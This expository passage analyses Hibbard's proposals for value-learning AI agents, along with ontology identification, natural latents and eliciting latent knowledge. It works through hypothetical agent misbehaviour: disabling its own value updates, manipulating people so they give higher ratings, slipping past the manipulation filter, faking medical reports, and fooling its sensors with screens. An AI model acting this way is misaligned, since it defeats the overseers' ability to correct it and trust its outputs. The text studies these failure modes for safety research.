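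Each action has its own judges, so the records already include past updates to the model and to people's values. In Hibbard's proposal, the agent learns this whole procedure, including the updates, so it has no fixed utility function for the next update to contradict. In an email to the researcher Benja Fallenstein that February, Hibbard (2015) wrote that the agent can learn a function that includes every element of its own definition.

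This seems to weaken the motive for removing updates without eliminating it. The formula still scores everything that follows an action by the values people held just before it. If the agent disabled its updates and kept the cars, the result would score 0.8 by those earlier values at every later step, compared with 0.5 once an updated agent had removed the cars. Disabling the updates would therefore have a high value. The agent is less likely to discover this than one that plans ahead, because it has to learn from experience that such actions have high value.

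### A filter against manipulation

Changing the judges also brings back the corruption problem. If the agent made people easier to please, its later actions would get higher ratings, and it might learn to keep altering people. Hibbard adds a filter to prevent this. For each past action, the agent compares two sets of ratings of the events that followed, one from people as they were just before the action and one from people as they were later. If the earlier people would have rated the events 0.6 on average and the later people rate them 0.9, the difference is +0.3, so the action scores zero, however good its results were.

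The designers choose one of three conditions for passing the filter. The strictest allows no increase in ratings at any later time. A looser one requires only that the average difference not be above zero. The third gives more weight to later times and requires that ratings show no upward trend.

For example, suppose the differences at three successive times are +0.3, −0.1 and −0.1. The action fails the strict condition because of the first difference, and it fails the average condition because the differences add up to +0.1. It passes the trend condition because 1 × 0.3 − 2 × 0.1 − 3 × 0.1 = −0.2.

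All three conditions compare ratings before and after an action without accounting for what would have happened anyway. Suppose people are slowly getting used to robot nurses, and would rate a world full of them a little higher each year whatever the agent did. The agent's actions would then tend to score zero, and if all did, the agent would have no reason to prefer one to another.

Honest education would count as manipulation too. An agent that taught people how a vaccine works would score zero if they then rated the subsequent vaccination campaign more highly. Yet Hibbard expects his agent to improve education and reduce poverty, and he names both as major causes of change in human values.

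The filter can also miss real manipulation. If people's ratings were about to fall from 0.6 to 0.4, and the agent manipulated people to keep the ratings at 0.6, the difference would be zero and the action would pass. The agent could also manipulate one group into giving higher ratings while another group's ratings fell, since the filter uses only the average. Even disabling the updates would pass, because people who had come to prefer a city without cars would rate the cars 0.5 instead of 0.8, a difference of −0.3.

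An agent could account for ordinary drift in human values by comparing an action's effects with a prediction of what would have happened without it. *Pitfalls of Learning a Reward Function Online* (2020) calls a learning process "unriggable" if the agent's actions do not influence it in expectation, so changes that would happen anyway do not violate the condition. But honest teaching can also change people's values in a predictable direction, and such a condition would not by itself distinguish teaching from manipulation.

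### No proof for the full design

Hibbard's 2012 proof does apply to one version of the design he describes. In that version, the utility function scores each step by the preferences of the people living just before it. Once people prefer a city without cars, removing the cars has a utility of 0.8, so the agent gains nothing by disabling its updates. The filter is also stricter in this version, because utility is zero as long as any past action fails it.

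The proof still requires enough computing power for an exact calculation, but Hibbard designed the self-modeling agent for a world in which no agent has that much. It also learns the values of actions instead of calculating ahead, can be damaged or altered by its environment, and sometimes acts at random so that rivals cannot predict it. Hibbard therefore has no proof that the designers' intention will survive as the agent develops. He recommends estimating and reducing the probability of failure, and warns that a proposal this complex is likely to contain errors.

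He also calls the design "collectivist and intrusive" and writes that it doesn't match his somewhat libertarian instincts. The agent has to know people well enough to predict how each would rate any future. Hibbard prefers this design to giving every person or group a separate AI system, because competition among the systems might be dangerous.

Hibbard suggests that people could opt out. Someone might refuse to talk to a surrogate but still have a model human, perhaps a less accurate one. Anyone who refused to have a model human would have no direct influence on the agent and could rely only on other people's compassion.

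## When the model's concepts change: 2011 to 2026

Hibbard's agent keeps relearning its environment model, and a new model may describe the world in different concepts. A goal stated in the old concepts may then have no clear meaning. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, describes an agent that has learned classical physics and aims to keep a region of space at a particular temperature. Its utility function calculates the temperature from the movement of atoms. If the agent switches to a quantum model, the new model may not refer to atoms, in which case the utility function can't calculate the temperature.

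An agent that seeks reward avoids this problem because its goal refers only to its observations, and the possible observations stay the same whatever model it uses. De Blanc was not satisfied with this solution because, like Hibbard, he worried that the agent might manipulate its reward. Basing the goal on a model can avoid that manipulation, but then changes in the model can affect the goal.

### Translating a goal from one model to another

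De Blanc looked for a systematic way to translate a utility function from an old model to a new one. He used simple models with a finite number of hidden states. Each action moves the model to a new state with some probability, and the state determines how likely each observation is. The translation is a map φ, which gives a probability distribution over the old model's states for each state of the new model. The utility of a new state s is the average utility of the old states s′ that it maps to:

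U_new(s) = Σ φ(s′ | s) U_old(s′), summed over the old states s′

To choose φ, de Blanc also uses a map in the other direction. Translating a state from either model into the other, applying an action there, and translating the result back should give the same prediction as applying the action in the original model. The two models should also predict the same observations. De Blanc measures each mismatch with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one probability distribution approximates another, and searches for the maps that minimize the total. The result doesn't depend on how the states are labeled.

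He tested the method on an agent that believes its corridor has four places. The agent can step left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then learns that the corridor has five places. In the best of ten searches, the two ends of the new corridor mapped to the two ends of the old one, the new second place to the old second, and the new fourth to the old third. The middle place mapped to the old second and third places with a probability of about 0.5 each. The right end therefore keeps its utility of 1 and every other place has 0, which matches intuition.

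Other goals would be harder to translate. Suppose the agent's goal had been to stand in the third of the four places. That place was both the third from the left and the one next to the right end, but in the longer corridor these are different places. De Blanc's map gives a utility of 1 to the place next to the right end and about 0.5 to the third from the left. We can't tell from the original goal whether the designers wanted this.

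The maps are also inaccurate in the middle of the corridor. An agent that steps right from the middle place always reaches the fourth. If it predicts the result of that step by way of the old model, it gives the fourth place a probability of only about 0.36, and the right end about 0.50.

De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc. It covers only finite models with unchanged sensors and actions, and it takes too much computation for large models. He hopes others will find better methods and suggests studying how people reinterpret their values when their picture of the world changes.

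### Matching the goal afresh

Hibbard's 2012 design offers a different answer, though the paper does not cite de Blanc. The designers' specification stays the same, and the agent matches it afresh to each model it learns. This doesn't require the old model, so translation errors can't build up. In the corridor example, translating either of the old middle places into the new model and back returns the same place with a probability of only about 0.85, so a goal translated through a long series of models might gradually turn into a different one.

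Hibbard compares his agent to people, who learn models of the world and then attach their motives to things in those models, such as their mothers. He expects that the match between its goals and its model may change as the agent learns, but the result depends on a matching algorithm that he left unspecified. His proof that the agent can compute its utility in finite time requires the algorithm to stop eventually, whether or not it finds a match, but doesn't require the match to be correct. A wrong match may be worse than none, because the agent would pursue the wrong goal.

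How well a specification works after the model's concepts change depends on what it refers to. Photographs and recordings of John Smith don't refer to atoms, so the agent can search any model for whatever produces such sights and sounds. His health is harder to specify. If the designers describe it in terms of cells and organs, a later model might not contain those concepts. A description in terms of medical test results is more likely to keep working, but the agent might match it to the results themselves, which it could fake.

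In the book, Hibbard suggests that designers could add ready-made functions for known physical, biological and social processes to the language in which the agent writes its models. He offers this as a way to speed up learning, but it might also help with matching. A program's length would include calls to these functions but not their definitions, so the agent's preference for short programs would favor models that use them. If the agent's model used a function for the human body, the designers would know where to look for John Smith's health. They would no longer know this if the agent later found a better model that didn't use the function.

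### Finding diamonds in an unknown model

AI safety researchers call the general problem ontology identification. Pärnpuu (2016), in *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents*, reports that Yudkowsky describes it as the problem of designing an agent's preferences so that it pursues the same facts about the real world even as it changes how it represents that world. The usual example is an AI that should turn as much matter as possible into diamond. Diamond can be defined simply as carbon atoms that each bond to four other carbon atoms, so the example avoids the difficulty of defining human values. It also assumes that the AI has unlimited computing power.

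Even so, the designers don't know how the AI represents the world. Suppose the AI considers every program that might predict its observations, as AIXI does. The program that predicts best may contain a detailed model of the world, but nothing in it indicates which parts stand for carbon.

The designers could instead allow only models made of labeled atoms, so that they can count the carbon, but they would then face the problem of unknown physics. An AI built this way in 1900 could not adopt a quantum model when it came across evidence of quantum effects, because its designers had allowed only classical atoms. Its best remaining explanation might be that a giant computer made of classical atoms is simulating a quantum world and feeding the results to its camera. The AI would then try to make diamonds in the imaginary world that contains the computer and would place no value on real ones.

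An AI could face the same problem without discovering new physics, because ordinary learning can also change how its model represents familiar things. Some of these changes raise questions about what the designers value. An AI that learns about isotopes has to decide whether carbon-14, which has two more neutrons than ordinary carbon, counts as carbon. The concept of a person raises a similar question about how much chimpanzees should matter, since they share some human mental abilities but not others.

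Pärnpuu argues that ontology identification is several problems, and separates changes in a model's level of detail from changes in context. The discovery of particles smaller than atoms is a change in detail. The meaning of a pointing finger depends on context, since the gesture is neutral in some cultures and very insulting in others. A more detailed model of the finger would not reveal the insult, but people from those cultures could explain it.

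### Asking people instead of searching the model

In Hibbard's later design, modeled humans rate scenes from a possible future, so nobody has to find "health" or "happiness" among the model's variables.

This method could still work after a complete change of concepts. Suppose the agent replaces a model made of atoms with one made of quantum fields. If both models predict people accurately, both will predict that a certain woman, shown the same scenes and asked the same question, answers 0.6. The agent can use her answer without knowing which features of the quantum fields make up her happiness. As with a reward-seeking agent, the goal depends on inputs and outputs that stay the same when the model changes, but here the number comes from a person's judgment. Hibbard also allows the agent to gain new sensors and kinds of action. Each old observation or action has a counterpart in the larger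 set, so the agent can still use its records of earlier conversations.

The people who give the ratings also reinterpret their own values. Pärnpuu imagines a devout Christian who loses her faith but still wants to help the poor, now justifying this by appeal to the common good. Designers wouldn't need a theory of how her old values translate into new ones, because the agent could update its model of her and ask again.

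The agent still has to match each person on its list, and the channel for talking to that person, to something in its model. During training, each surrogate agent talks with one person, so the agent could identify her as whoever answers on her channel, but someone else might be using her device. Hibbard's rule that dead people count as a rating of 0 also requires the agent to recognize a death in its model. Silence isn't enough evidence, because the person might only have lost her phone. These tasks are easier than finding happiness among the model's variables, but a change of concepts could affect them too. For example, if people could one day run copies of their minds on computers, the agent would need to know whether someone counts as dead when her body has died but her copy is still running.

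### A future with fooled sensors

Another weakness is that Hibbard's agent makes the scenes from the observations its model predicts it would receive. Suppose the agent could cover its cameras with screens that show a thriving city while the real city decays. An accurate model would predict images of the thriving city, so the model humans would see that city and might rate it 0.9. If honest work would lead to a real city that they rate 0.7, the agent scores higher by putting up the screens.

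This is another form of self-delusion. The agent knows about the screens and its model is correct, but its utility depends on what its sensors receive. Everitt and Hutter's theorem doesn't apply, because it assumes that utility does not depend on the delusion.

Hibbard's safeguards against altering people don't solve this problem. If people in the future rated their own lives, the residents of the decaying city would give low ratings, but the agent could tamper with their answers on the way. Having people in the present rate the future protects their answers, but the agent could then tamper with the scenes they see. The later filter would find no difference if earlier and later people had the same values and saw the same false scenes.

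Hibbard does not discuss this case in the book. He comes closest when he concedes that seeing a future is less accurate than experiencing it. He still expects people as a whole to give low ratings to catastrophes they see, but this doesn't help if the scenes hide the catastrophe. He also argues that agents with model-based utility functions will protect their ability to observe the world, but this agent has something to gain by giving up that ability.

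The deception might be difficult in practice, because the agent would have to fool every sensor that contributes to the scenes, and model humans who can choose where to look might notice inconsistencies. It would be more reliable to make the scenes from the model's internal states, as if an imaginary camera stood in the real street. But the designers would then need to know how the model represents streets and light, which brings back the matching problem. Like de Blanc's map φ, the scenes translate a state of the agent's model into terms that people can judge, and the screens corrupt that translation.

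### Whether solving this would help with learning values

Researchers disagree about how much a solution to ontology identification would help an AI learn what people want. Some argue that the main difficulty would remain even if people and the AI shared all their concepts. A person who loses a chess game may have wanted to lose or may have played badly, and an AI that learns from behavior has to tell the difference. A method that could do this reliably would probably also recognize mistakes caused by a person's inaccurate picture of the world. On this view, solving ontology identification separately would add little.

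Researchers who work on ontology identification reply that they see few promising ways to attack the main difficulty directly. They add that an AI with a concrete physical task, such as making diamonds, would need a solution anyway. Others study the problem mainly as a step toward a general theory of intelligence.

The case for working on ontology identification seems stronger for Hibbard's design. His agent asks people for ratings, so it doesn't have to infer every preference from behavior. But those ratings are useful only if people know what they are rating, and a solution could help the agent show them the real city.

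### Finding concepts in learned models

More recent work on natural latents is about when a concept in one model must also be present in another. A natural latent is a quantity whose value you can work out from either of two parts of a system, and once you know its value, neither part gives any further information about the other. The temperature of a gas in a sealed tank is a rough example, where the two parts are the halves of the tank.

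Suppose two models make the same predictions about both parts. One contains a natural latent L, and the other contains a variable V that accounts for the whole connection between the parts. Then V must determine L. Given V, the two parts are independent, but L can be worked out from either part, and the two results always agree. Independent results can always agree only if V fixes their value.

This would give Hibbard some assurance that a concept like temperature can carry over to a new model, even one without atoms. The agent would still have to identify which quantity a specification refers to, and health or happiness may not meet the conditions. The result also assumes that the models make the same predictions, but an agent often changes its model because the new one predicts better.

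Interpretability research, which studies what goes on inside trained neural networks, offers a possible matching algorithm. Researchers can train a small program, called a probe, to recognize a concept from a network's internal values. For John Smith's health, they would train the probe on cases in which they knew whether he was well, and they could train a new one whenever the model changed. But if his medical reports were accurate in all those cases, a probe for "healthy" and a probe for "reported healthy" would fit the examples equally well. Yudkowsky made the same objection about smiles. An agent that tried to increase the output of the "reported healthy" probe would have a reason to fake the reports.

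The problem of eliciting latent knowledge is even closer to the case of the screens. The aim is to get a model to report what it has worked out about the world, including facts that its sensors don't show. With a solution, Hibbard's agent could tell the model humans that screens cover the cameras and that the city behind them is in decay. But people can train a model to report truthfully only on questions whose answers they can check. On those questions, a model that reports what a person watching the cameras would believe may do as well as one that reports the truth. A solution would not supply the ratings either, so Hibbard would still need the model humans.

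Language models make his idea of questioning simulated people more practical than it was in 2015. They can answer questions in ordinary language while imitating many kinds of people, and developers don't have to find those people's values inside the network first. But a convincing imitation may not accurately predict how a particular person would rate an unfamiliar future. Even a perfect imitation would give the thriving city on the screens a high rating if the person being imitated would have believed it was real.
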